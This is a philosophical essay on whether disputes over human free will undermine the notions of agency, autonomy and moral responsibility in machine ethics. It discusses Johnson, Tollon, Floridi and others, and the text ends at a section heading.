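# Whether the disagreement over human free will undermines the use of agency and responsibility in machine ethics

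## What philosophers dispute about free will and moral responsibility

Suppose a hospital pump gives patients a sedative, and its software sets the dose from their pulse and breathing. A sensor comes loose, the software misreads the signal and raises the dose, and a woman suffers brain damage. Her family wants to know who is to blame. The nurse accepted the pump's setting, as the hospital had instructed. The maker trained the software on data from thousands of past patients and could not have predicted what it would do with this one. Some people will say that the software made a terrible decision. Others will answer that it decided nothing, and that only the people involved can have done wrong.

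Everyone in this debate relies on some idea of what it means to act, to choose and to deserve blame. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how these ideas apply to humans, and they still disagree about whether people have free will and whether anyone ever deserves blame. Some writers infer from this disagreement that the ideas cannot help us judge machines. Others reply that nobody can describe machines, govern them or answer for the harm they do without these ideas.

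The argument belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how artificial systems can act morally, and of how people should judge what those systems do. Much of the field is practical. A care robot needs a way to determine how often to remind an old man to take his tablets, and whether to tell his daughter when he refuses. Its designers have to decide whether it should aim at the best overall result or treat his privacy as off limits, and someone has to decide whether a robot should do this job at all. Other questions in the field are conceptual, such as whether the robot acts in the sense that the daughter does, and whether it could do wrong.

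An agent is something that acts. A woman acts when she kicks a ball, but when a doctor taps her knee and her leg jerks, something merely happens in her. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and some of their accounts are much easier for a machine to satisfy than others. A moral agent is an agent that can do right or wrong, though philosophers dispute whether it must also be open to blame. An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that is a moral agent, or that people treat as one.

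### Control, knowledge and desert

As Caruso and Pereboom point out in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, people do not normally think that animals, very young children or patients with dementia are morally responsible for what they do. They do hold a normal adult responsible for knowingly doing wrong without an excuse. Philosophers usually identify two conditions for responsibility. The person must have had enough control over the action, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing and that it was wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mixed up the labels has control over the injection but does not know that the drug is the wrong one. A man who hits his neighbour during a seizure has no control over his movements, even if he knows that hitting people is wrong.

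Free will is the control over one's choices that is commonly thought necessary for deserving praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), many contemporary philosophers define free will as the control that moral responsibility requires, and treat the knowledge it also requires as a separate condition. This definition leaves open what the control consists of. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) gives the example of judges, who attribute a planned crime to the criminal's free will but not an injury that a sleepwalker causes. Judges do not ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or had chosen his own character from scratch, and philosophers disagree, roughly, about whether they should ask something like that.

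Some blame is meant only to teach. A parent may scold a three-year-old for hitting his sister without thinking that he deserves to suffer for it. When philosophers ask whether people are ever truly responsible, they generally mean responsible in a stronger sense, which Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) defines an agent as responsible in this sense if the action is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, and praise if she understood that it was morally exemplary. The desert is basic because she deserves the blame or praise just for having performed the action with that understanding, not because of any good that blaming her would do or rules that people would agree to live by.

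One way to isolate basic desert is to imagine an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when doing so can no longer deter, reform or protect anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this thought experiment to Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris, among others. If it would still be right for the judge to treat a murderer slightly worse than a nurse, then the murderer basically deserves it. If it would be pointless cruelty, then nobody has basic desert, and any justification for punishment must rest on something else. Most other senses of "responsible" are not in dispute, such as the causal sense in which a fallen branch is responsible for a hole in the roof.

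Pereboom denies that people have free will, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended for decades. Yet Pereboom agrees with Dennett that people shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways, even if everything they do has causes stretching back before their birth. He denies only that this kind of control is enough for basic desert.

### The consequence argument

The best-known threat to free will is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix one future. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future, since the calculation might be too hard for anyone to do. It also allows deliberation to affect what people do. If a woman thinks hard about whether to take a job and then takes it, her thinking was one of the causes. The threat comes from the fact that, if determinism is true, her thinking also had causes, in a chain that goes back to before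 there were people.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and their main argument is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen put into its standard form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). It goes like this:

1. If determinism is true, then the state of the world in the remote past, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that anyone does now.
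2. No one has any choice about the remote past.
3. No one has any choice about the laws of nature.
4. If no one has any choice about certain facts, or about whether those facts lead to some further fact, then no one has any choice about the further fact.
5. So if determinism is true, no one has any choice about anything that anyone does now.

In symbols, N*p* means "*p* is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". P describes the remote past, L the laws, and A some present act. Determinism makes it a necessary truth that if P, then if L, then A. No one has a choice about necessary truths, so N(P → (L → A)). Step 4 is the rule that N*p* and N(*p* → *q*) together give N*q*. With NP, this rule gives N(L → A). With NL, it then gives NA, which means that no one had any choice about the act.

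Compatibilists have to reject one of the steps, and they usually dispute what "having a choice" means. In a well-known reply, David Lewis considers a man who keeps his hand down in a deterministic world. Lewis argues that if the man could have raised it, he was able to do something such that, had he done it, the past or the laws would have been slightly different. This is a much weaker claim than that he was able to break a law of nature, which nobody believes. According to Lewis, the argument is persuasive because it confuses the two claims. Incompatibilists are not satisfied with the weaker ability, because raising his hand still required a difference in something that the man could do nothing about. The two sides are then disagreeing about what "could have" means in the sense that matters for blame, which no experiment can settle.

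Libertarians (the name is unrelated to politics here) accept the consequence argument and are confident that people have free will, so they conclude that determinism is false, at least at some of the moments when people choose. This fits how many people picture a decision, as a fork in the road with both branches open.

### Frankfurt's case

Both sides long assumed that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case against that principle. Jones is thinking about shooting the mayor. Black wants the mayor dead and can control Jones's brain, but would rather not do so. He watches Jones and will make him decide to shoot only if Jones shows some sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons and shoots the mayor, and Black does not intervene.

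Jones could not have avoided shooting the mayor, because Black was ready to make sure he did it. Yet Jones seems fully to blame. Black's presence made no difference to what Jones thought, wanted or did, and it would be odd if a man who did nothing gave Jones an excuse. If that is right, a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. The consequence argument could then be sound without ruling out moral responsibility.

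Critics of the case, among them Robert Kane and David Widerker, pose a dilemma about the sign Black watches for. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something earlier already fixed his decision, and an incompatibilist will not grant that Jones is to blame. If the sign is only a rough guide, Jones could still have decided differently at the last moment, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to escape the dilemma, and the literature on them is very large.

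Dennett made a similar point about a real person, Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. People do not think him any less responsible for his stand. List disagrees about the example. He thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. Like List, many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism still think it requires alternatives to choose from, but they understand "alternative" in a way that determinism does not rule out.

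Even if Frankfurt is right that responsibility does not require alternatives, compatibilism does not follow. An incompatibilist can accept his point and argue that determinism still threatens responsibility because it rules out sourcehood, which means being the origin of one's acts in the way that responsibility seems to require. On this view, Jones is to blame only if the decision really began with him, and in a deterministic world it began long before.

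### Why chance does not help

The standard interpretation of quantum mechanics has led many people to doubt determinism, which may seem to help the libertarian. However, physicists have not refuted determinism, and deterministic interpretations remain available. Chance would also create a separate problem for the libertarian.

A woman finds a wallet and is torn between returning it and keeping the cash. If nothing in the past or the laws of nature settles what she will do, she could return it in one world and keep the cash in another with exactly the same history up to the moment of decision, including her upbringing, thoughts and temptation. Nothing about her would then explain why she did one thing rather than the other, so the difference looks like luck. Sceptics sometimes say that the agent has disappeared, because her character and reasons led her to the decision but there was nothing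 more she could do to settle it. It is hard to see how she could deserve blame for keeping the cash if she did not settle whether she kept it or returned it.

The libertarian Kane replies that a torn person is trying to do both things at once, so whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do and had reasons to do. Other libertarians say that the person herself, rather than any event inside her, causes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that sceptics concede such a power could in theory supply the missing control, but object that nothing in the best physical theories includes such a power.

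The most common route to responsibility scepticism, the view that no one ever deserves blame or praise in the basic desert sense, combines two lines of thought. If earlier causes fix what people do, their actions trace back to factors beyond their control. (Pereboom supports this step with stories about neuroscientists who programme a man to reason selfishly.) If chance plays a part, people do not control the chance. Either way, they lack the control that basic desert requires. The sceptics' position does not depend on whether determinism is true, which is why few sceptics today defend determinism.

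Scepticism applies to praise as much as to blame. Caruso and Pereboom quote Albert Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929, "I claim credit for nothing", because he believed that forces beyond human control determine everything. Milder sceptics allow that someone might deserve blame but think that no one ever has good enough evidence to say so in a particular case.

### What philosophers believe

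The 2020 PhilPapers Survey provides reasonably good figures on how many philosophers hold each view. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results. Bourget and Chalmers wrote to 7,685 academic philosophers around the world, nearly all of whom worked in departments that teach in English or had published in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The free will question offered compatibilism, libertarianism and "no free will". Respondents could accept a view or lean toward it, and the table counts both.

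| Answer | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

The last two columns cover a narrower group of mostly high-ranking departments and count responses slightly differently, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first column. The results in them changed very little over eleven years. Most of the remaining respondents in 2020 had given the question some thought. PhilPapers' *Free will*, the results page for this question, lists 4.6% as undecided, 2.5% who found the question too unclear to answer and 1.0% who thought there was no fact of the matter.

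About 78% of respondents chose compatibilism or libertarianism, and so believe people have free will, assuming that those who picked compatibilism over "no free will" believe this. About 30% chose libertarianism or "no free will", the two answers that normally go with thinking free will incompatible with determinism. Libertarians are in both groups because they agree with compatibilists that people have free will and with sceptics about what free will would require.

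The survey figures are good evidence that the disagreement is real and stable, and that the denial of free will is a minority view with a steady following. Respondents may differ from the people who ignored the email, but when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and field of specialisation, each of the three figures moved by less than half a percentage point. They could not correct for everything, and they acknowledge a strong bias toward English-language, analytic philosophy. They also do not claim that the majority view is likely to be true, since it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth. Libertarianism, for instance, correlates with belief in God (0.45), but the correlation does not establish which belief supports the other, or whether something else supports both.

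A further difficulty, and the most important one here, is that the survey covered free will but not desert. Pereboom notes that some philosophers call themselves compatibilists because they think determinism leaves room for *some* worthwhile notion of responsibility, which need not involve basic desert. He says that nearly everyone in the debate, including him, is a compatibilist by that standard. He was surprised that as many as 12% in the earlier survey would deny free will if they understood the question that way. So we cannot count all of the 59% as believers in basic desert. An unknown share of them may agree with the sceptics about basic desert and disagree only about what to call the control people have.

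### Three disagreements, which come apart

The "free will debate" is therefore at least three disputes, and settling one does not necessarily settle the others.

One dispute is about what free will is. Pereboom uses the term for the strongest sort of control that a desert-based kind of responsibility requires. List uses it for the capacity to choose between options and control what one then does, which people rely on whenever they explain each other's behaviour. Two people could agree on every fact about the woman with the wallet and still disagree on whether she has free will, because they mean different things by it. Pereboom complains that participants sometimes talk past each other for this reason. But the dispute is probably not entirely verbal, because once both parties have said what they mean, they may well still disagree about whether control of List's kind is enough to make someone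 deserve to suffer.

Whether anyone has free will is a separate dispute, and the answer depends heavily on the definition. If free will requires the power to override the laws of nature, or control over everything that shaped one's character, then nobody has it, and showing this takes little argument. List thinks sceptics sometimes win by using such a demanding definition. The consequence argument and the luck objection are more serious because they start from a more modest idea, that a person's choices should be up to her. They then try to show that neither determinism nor chance allows this.

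Philosophers also dispute whether responsibility requires free will. It does by definition for anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires, but some philosophers separate the two. John Martin Fischer's semi-compatibilism, which draws heavily on cases like Frankfurt's, holds that people can be responsible in a deterministic world even if determinism takes away their freedom to do otherwise. Bruce Waller thinks that people have free will but are never morally responsible in the sense that would justify blame and punishment.

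Fischer and Waller could agree about how much freedom the nurse beside the pump had to question the setting and still disagree about whether she could deserve blame for leaving it alone. Whether she had free will and whether she is to blame are therefore separate questions, even before anyone asks about the software.

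## The argument that the dispute makes these notions unhelpful for machines

Some writers on machine ethics use free will to decide whether software could ever be to blame. Deborah Johnson does so more openly than most in *Computer systems* (2006), where she argues that computers can never be moral agents, partly because they lack the freedom that people have. Critics have singled out the theory of free will behind her account.

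### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson draws her conditions from action theory, the part of philosophy that studies what makes something an action. On her account, behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral evaluation, only if:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of desires, beliefs and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
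3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that can suffer harm or receive help.

Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions. When the hospital pump raises the dose, a change inside the software makes the motor run faster, more sedative flows, and a woman suffers as a result. But she argues that computers fail the first condition because they do not have mental states. She adds that even if we decided to call some of their states mental, they still would not have intendings to act, because an intending to act comes from the agent's freedom.

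Johnson illustrates this with two men. John thinks that Mary is about to do something terrible, wants her to stop and sees a gun within reach. He picks it up and shoots her. Jack has exactly the same beliefs and desires but does not shoot. Because John freely chose to shoot, he has an intending that Jack lacks. Johnson admits that this makes human behaviour somewhat mysterious, but she thinks morality and accountability make sense only because of this "mysterious, non-deterministic aspect of moral agency".

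This is libertarianism, although Johnson does not use the word. If accountability makes sense only because human behaviour is non-deterministic, then nobody would be accountable in a deterministic world. Johnson thinks people are accountable, so she must think determinism is false. She offers little argument for this because she aims to use the traditional conception of agency, not defend it. She does say that almost all moral theories presuppose it, even utilitarianism, which is about what people should choose and so presupposes that they can choose. But compatibilists also believe that people can choose, so she would need a further argument to get from choice to indeterminism.

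The story of John and Jack does not provide that argument, because two men with the same beliefs and desires could still differ in temperament, and that difference could determine what each does. If the men were instead alike in every respect up to the moment of decision, they would be in the same position as the woman with the wallet. Johnson regards the unexplained difference between the men as freedom, but according to the luck objection it is chance.

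Johnson also considers the reply that some computers are non-deterministic too. The usual example is a neural network, a program that learns from data and may behave in ways its programmers cannot follow. This is not a very good example, because an unpredictable program can still be deterministic. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether computers are, or ever will be, non-deterministic in the way humans are. She may be right, but that would show only that we do not know whether a computer could be free. She concludes that computers are not and can never be moral agents, but to do so she has to rely on her other claim, that computers have no mental states, which does not depend on free will.

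Johnson still denies that computers are morally neutral. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the mine's designer meant to kill that child, but the mine exploded because the designer made it respond to pressure and the soldiers buried it there. Johnson therefore thinks it would be a mistake to treat the explosion as a natural event like a rockfall. She takes the same view of a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm and learns better ways of breaking in. The designer may not know exactly what the program is doing, but Johnson thinks this only means that the designer took a risk. She calls the mine and the program "moral entities" because they contribute to what people do and make a moral difference, though neither is a moral agent by itself. This part of her view does not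 require the soldiers' intentions to be non-deterministic.

### Causing, acting for someone, and autonomy

Johnson later returned to the subject with Merel Noorman in *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014), which distinguishes three things people might mean when they call an artefact an agent.

They might mean that the artefact makes a difference to what happens, as the thermostat in Johnson's refrigerator does by keeping her food from spoiling. Johnson and Noorman accept calling artefacts moral agents in this causal sense when the difference matters morally, as it does with landmines and ambulances. They warn only that the word "agent" can hide the people involved. The refrigerator works only if Johnson plugs it in and pays her electricity bill, and the power company's staff come to work.

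People might also mean that the artefact acts for someone, as a literary agent acts for a novelist. Engineers delegate a police officer's job at a crossroads to a traffic light, for example. Johnson and Noorman accept this sense too, but as a metaphor. A novelist who hires an agent hands over responsibility along with the task. The agent uses her own judgement in the negotiations and has to explain herself if the contract turns out badly. If a clock's hands spin backwards, the clock is broken, and we blame the people who made it because nobody handed responsibility to the clock.

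The third meaning is autonomy, a word that Johnson and Noorman think has two senses people should keep apart. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without immediate human control, as the refrigerator does. Moral autonomy is the capacity to choose freely how to act. Johnson and Noorman think morality depends on this capacity, because rules about what a being ought to do are pointless if the being cannot choose. They reserve moral autonomy for humans.

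Johnson and Noorman describe moral autonomy differently from how Johnson did in 2006. They say that humans act for reasons, and that intentional behaviour lies "outside the ordinary realm of material causality". An artefact's behaviour, by contrast, results from causes, whether or not those causes are deterministic. On this account, adding randomness to a computer would clearly not make it free. But the new claim is at least as controversial as the old one. Many philosophers, including some libertarians, think that a person's reasons are among the causes of what she does, and Johnson's own third condition was that the agent's internal state causes her action. Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that philosophers are still trying to work out how people could be free, and whether they are.

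### Tollon's objection

Fabio Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, accepts the first two kinds of agency and objects to both senses of autonomy.

Tollon challenges the engineering sense of "autonomous" with an argument from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. People prepare a system and run it, and when it hits an error they take it back, fix it and run it again. Its performance depends on both stages, so any intelligence it has is partly the work of its developers. Tollon infers that "autonomous" does not refer to anything in how engineers design systems, although it may still reasonably describe what a system does. This inference seems hasty, because engineers usually mean only that a system runs without help between repairs, as a pump can even if it goes back to the workshop every month.

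Tollon objects to the moral sense of autonomy because, he says, Johnson presupposes libertarianism, which is controversial and far from generally accepted. He argues that she brings "unnecessary metaphysical baggage" into a debate about machines by resting moral autonomy on human freedom. We would then have to settle whether humans have free will before we could understand the debate about autonomy, and he thinks this question may be intractable.

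He is right about what Johnson presupposes, at least in 2006. He exaggerates the consequences, since people can understand a debate without settling it, and Johnson's position without deciding whether it is true. But anyone who wants to *use* her criterion has a problem, because they can't say that the pump fails to meet a condition the nurse meets unless they believe the nurse meets it.

Tollon also thinks that people too easily infer responsibility from autonomy, since a system can be autonomous without being responsible for what it does. He quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote in a paper on military robots that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon's counterexample is a drone that flies and attacks without human control after a human programs the location before take-off. There are no terrorists at the location, and the strike kills civilians. The drone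 is autonomous, but human error caused the harm, and nobody would hold the drone morally responsible.

The example counts against anyone who thinks that engineering autonomy is enough for responsibility. Johnson and Noorman do not hold that view, and say explicitly that operating independently does not give an artefact moral standing, so they can agree with Tollon's verdict on the drone. It is also an easy case, as Tollon more or less admits when he calls it an oversimplification. A human picked the wrong place, and we know who it was. If the drone had chosen the target itself, after learning from thousands of earlier missions, it would be much less obvious that the harm was due to human error.

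To refute Johnson's claim about humans, Tollon would need a case of someone who is responsible but lacks libertarian free will. The story of Jones and the mayor is not such a case, because it leaves open whether the decision must begin with Jones. Tollon's drone example therefore separates responsibility from the weak kind of autonomy but does not affect its connection with the strong kind.

Tollon rejects one notion of autonomy, but he does not claim that the free will dispute undermines all talk of agency. He mentions several notions that he finds more plausible, such as the ability to act in line with one's aims, to govern oneself, or to act without coercion or manipulation, and leaves others to develop them. In his master's thesis, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019), he goes much further, arguing that some machines clearly qualify as agents and that there is a strong case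 that machines are moral agents or will be very soon. He even thinks that a machine might one day be morally responsible for something for which no human is. He is therefore enthusiastic about artificial moral agency, and wants to remove the baggage because it stands in the way.

### What the wider debate takes for granted

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the debate on artificial moral agents in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and found that most participants do not say what they think human freedom involves. Several participants say that a moral agent needs free will or autonomy. Some add that a machine could never have it, others that a future machine might, and one claims that only machines could be truly free. But according to Behdadi and Munthe, these writers assume that humans have free will, then ask whether a machine could be the origin of its actions in the way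 that humans supposedly are. They do not engage with the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Behdadi and Munthe name Johnson as the exception, since she does say what she thinks human freedom involves.

Behdadi and Munthe base this on their reading of the literature and did not count how many papers neglect the issue. They suggest that it is neglected because the debate probably began as a place for applying philosophical theories and for computer scientists and engineers to think about philosophical questions, and because the leading philosophers of moral responsibility have mostly stayed out of it.

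The omission matters because compatibilists and libertarians would ask different questions about a machine. A compatibilist might ask whether the pump's software can compare options and respond to reasons for and against each one. A libertarian would also ask whether anything in the software leaves the outcome open in the right way. If one author writes that machines lack free will and another that they could have it, they may not be disagreeing about machines. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that this happens often. They find many concepts of moral agency in the debate, often poorly explained, and think the positions conflict much less than their defenders suppose.

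### The argument in general form

Tollon directs his objection at Johnson, but it suggests a more general argument, which goes like this:

1. Philosophers disagree about whether human beings have free will.
2. The notion of moral agency that people apply to machines requires free will.
3. If philosophers do not agree that humans meet a criterion, then the criterion cannot sort machines from humans.
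4. So this notion of moral agency does not help us judge machines.

Tollon does not put the argument this way, and given his views about machines, he would reject premise 2 in its general form. It is still worth testing, because someone must believe roughly this to conclude from the free will dispute that the notions are unhelpful.

Premise 1 is true, but how much philosophers disagree depends on what "free will" means. Most respondents to the PhilPapers survey believe that people have free will, but fewer than a fifth are libertarians. If a moral agent needs only free will of some kind, most philosophers think that humans qualify. Johnson's criterion faces a more serious problem than disagreement, because most philosophers think either that humans lack the kind of free will she describes or that free will consists of something else.

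Premise 2 has the opposite problem. It is fairly plausible if "free will" means something modest, such as the capacity to choose between options, but it is much less plausible that everyone who calls a machine a moral agent, or denies that it is one, has libertarian free will in mind. Kenneth Himma, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, lists making free choices among the requirements for moral agency, along with deliberating about what one ought to do and applying moral rules correctly in clear cases. None of these requirements mentions determinism. The argument therefore risks equivocation. Someone may defend premise 1 by pointing to the controversy over libertarianism and premise 2 by pointing out that agents make choices, without noticing that the two premises use "free will" in different senses.

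Even on the modest reading, premise 2 is not true of every notion in use. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, for example, define moral agency without mentioning free will. Sullins (2006) argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He requires, among other things, that the robot be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and that we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. Johnson and Noorman themselves allow two senses in which an artefact can be a moral agent without choosing anything.

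A defender of the argument could reply that these are moral agents in name only, and that the interesting notion is the one connected with blame. That may be right, but then the argument's conclusion should be limited to that notion. It would not follow that we should stop asking whether a robot can do wrong in Sullins's sense.

Johnson may not need free will to exclude computers from moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe reduce her account to four conditions, none of which is freedom. An entity must cause a physical event with its body, have desires and beliefs of its own that give it a reason to act, act because of them, and produce an effect of moral importance. Someone who thinks that computers have no desires or beliefs could use this shorter version to exclude them without taking a position on determinism, though defending that view of computers' minds would be hard.

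### Disagreement about theories and disagreement about cases

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is too strong as it stands. Philosophers can disagree about what free will is and whether anyone has it, while agreeing about many particular cases.

Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics disagree about what free will requires, but they agree that the landmine has none. Compatibilists, for example, deny that it has free will because it does not weigh options or respond to reasons. The three groups also agree about many human cases. All of them would excuse the nurse with the mislabelled drug and the man having a seizure.

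The two sides even agree to some extent about how humans compare with machines. Sceptics such as Pereboom grant that people have robust control over what they do. So compatibilists, libertarians and many sceptics could all accept that *if* anything is a moral agent in the demanding sense, normal adults are and landmines are not. Someone who accepts this can distinguish the soldier from the mine without knowing whether determinism is true. If she continues to blame people, she has a reason to blame the soldier and not the mine.

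The agreement ends when machines become more sophisticated. The software in the pump might, for example, compare several doses, consider the patient's history, change its plan when a doctor gives it a reason to, and learn from its mistakes. Some compatibilists may think that this is most of what free will requires. A libertarian may think that it is irrelevant unless the outcome was open, and Johnson would add that we could not tell whether it was open in the right way. Their theories therefore give different answers about the pump, though they agree about the landmine, which nobody needed a theory to decide.

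Behdadi and Munthe describe another way a criterion can fail to distinguish machines from humans. Some authors argue that a machine cannot be the origin of its acts because someone else designed it. But nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. If outside influence like this disqualifies machines, it seems to disqualify people too, and relaxing the criterion to include people makes it difficult to exclude all possible machines. Whether design is like upbringing is a further question. If it is, the criterion fails even if everyone agrees on how to apply it, so the problem is not simply disagreement.

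### A comparison with life

Biologists do not agree on what life is. They argue, for example, about whether viruses are alive, since viruses have genes and evolve but cannot reproduce outside a host cell. Biologists can still study oak trees and say that an oak is alive and a lump of granite is not. If "life" is useful without an agreed definition, "moral agent" may be too.

Johnson makes a similar point about the distinction between natural and human-made things. A stick is a natural object, but when a hunter throws it at an animal, it is also a tool. A genetically modified plant is a bit of both. She concedes that such cases blur the distinction but keeps it, because without it we could not ask what human beings have done to the world. Johnson and Noorman suggest that "agency" may be so widely useful because its meaning is blurry.

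The comparison shows that a concept can be useful before anyone has defined it, but it fails in at least three ways that matter here.

First, biologists disagree about borderline cases of life but agree about central ones, such as the oak tree. Philosophers disagree even about the central case of free will, a normal adult who knows what she is doing. A steady minority think that she does not have free will, so the debate has no example of it that everyone accepts.

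Second, biologists can find out how a virus copies itself, how it infects a cell and how to stop it without deciding whether it is alive. That label adds very little to a complete description of the virus, and getting it wrong harms nobody. Deciding whether someone deserves blame matters much more, because people treat those who deserve blame more harshly, and a mistake may mean that someone suffers for no good reason.

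Third, even if we could sort all the familiar cases without a definition, this would not help us much with sophisticated machines, which are new and have some of the usual features of agents but lack others. In this respect they are more like viruses than oak trees. The word "life" is also least helpful in biology for cases like viruses, and those are the cases where people most want a definition.

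### Three possible conclusions

If the premises hold only in part, we should not expect the full conclusion to follow. Someone might draw at least three conclusions from the free will dispute, and they need very different amounts of support.

The weakest conclusion is that authors should state which theory of free will they assume. Premise 1 and Behdadi and Munthe's findings are enough to support it. If Johnson had said she was assuming libertarianism, the compatibilist majority would have known at once which part of her argument to reject and which part, such as the discussion of the landmine, they could keep. The advice is easy to follow and would probably clear up some false disagreements. But it gives only conditional answers, such as that the pump is not a moral agent if libertarianism is true, and the patient's family may reasonably want more.

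A middle conclusion is that we should use other notions wherever we don't need the contested ones. Tollon recommends this for autonomy. Brey (2014) recommends something similar for moral agency. He uses the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications, so he can discuss what an artefact contributes to an outcome without calling it an agent. In the same volume as Johnson and Noorman, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers propose asking how an artefact changes a person's "action scheme", the actions open to her and how attractive each one is. The user remains responsible for what she does, and the designer has a "second-order responsibility" for changing her options.

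The middle conclusion seems right about Johnson's moral autonomy, because we can say most of what she wants to say about landmines and worms without it. But each replacement needs checking separately. Tollon suggests that autonomy might be the ability to act without manipulation, but manipulation is itself part of the free will debate. Pereboom thinks that ordinary causes beyond our control threaten responsibility just as manipulation by his imagined neuroscientists does, and compatibilists have to find a relevant difference. Brey's moral factors depend less on that debate, but they are also less informative, since a faulty sensor and a careless nurse are both factors in what happened to the patient.

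The argument doesn't support its strongest conclusion, that we should drop agency, autonomy and responsibility altogether when we judge machines. That conclusion would require premise 2 to be true of every notion that goes by these names and premise 3 to be true of easy cases as well as hard ones, and neither premise is true that broadly. Tollon keeps the notions of agency and even moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe want to stop asking what moral agency requires, but only so that people can ask how far to include machines in human practices of responsibility.

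The strong conclusion is also hard to confine to machines. Philosophers disagree about whether humans have free will. If this makes responsibility useless for judging the drone, it is hard to see why it would still be useful for judging the person who entered the wrong location, whom Tollon blames without hesitation. Johnson and Noorman want to hold the people who design and deploy artefacts responsible because people behave differently when they expect to have to answer for something. They say this effect does not depend on whether we justify responsibility on utilitarian or other grounds. A sceptic about basic desert could accept that reason and use it to hold the drone's programmer responsible without settling whether the programmer had free will.

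## Moral agency defined without free will

Someone who thinks the free will dispute can't be settled can try to define moral agency without free will. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility, and call their approach "mind-less morality". Floridi restates the view in *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (2014) and applies it to examples ranging from email filters to paint.

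### Levels of abstraction

Floridi thinks people argue fruitlessly about what an agent is because they do not first say which features of a thing they are considering. Alan Turing avoided this problem with intelligence. He chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked how a machine would have to perform in it to count as intelligent, without defining intelligence itself. Floridi and Sanders want to do the same for agency, and they call the chosen set of features a level of abstraction.

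A level of abstraction is a finite set of variables, which Floridi calls observables, each with a definite range of values. Suppose we overhear three people discussing something we can't see, probably a car but possibly a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not the original. Carole, an economist, complains about the price of spare parts. Each of them uses different observables. Anne's level includes the number of owners but not the state of the engine. A buyer would want both Anne's and Ben's observables, which together would make a lower, more concrete level.

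At any level, the current values of the observables make up a thing's state, and the thing has rules by which it moves from one state to another. It is an agent at that level if it meets three conditions:

1. Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without anything outside prompting the change.
3. Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

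Floridi adds these conditions because defining an agent as anything that starts a change would make an earthquake an agent. Autonomy here does not involve free choice, and Behdadi and Munthe prefer to call it "independence" to avoid the confusion.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi's clearest example is Menace, a machine that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads. Menace plays O and has a matchbox for each of the 300 or so positions it might face. The coloured beads in each box stand for the moves O could make from that position. On Menace's turn, the operator finds the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random to choose the move. After the game, he adjusts every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, he removes a bead for the move it made, so that it is less likely to make that move again. If the game was a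 draw, he replaces the bead he took out with two of the same colour, and if Menace won, with four. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we observe:

| Level | What we observe | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The moves and result of one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
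| System | The games, the boxes and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

In a single game, we cannot see Menace learn. Over a tournament it loses less and less, so its way of choosing moves seems to be changing, and it meets all three conditions. But if we can also look inside the boxes, we see that the rule has always been to draw a bead at random from the right box. Only the number of beads has changed, which at this level is a change of state. Menace is therefore an agent at the tournament level but not at the other two.

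The software in the hospital pump could be an agent in the same way. A nurse who sees only readings and doses over several months may notice that the software is learning. An engineer who inspects the program and all its stored data will find a fixed procedure for updating numbers. Floridi thinks the nurse's level of abstraction is appropriate for most modern software, since its users cannot read the code.

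The same reasoning seems to apply to people. If we could observe every particle in the nurse's brain, we might find that the laws of physics never change and that everything she learns is a change in her brain's state. At that level she would fail the adaptability condition too.

### Accountable but not responsible

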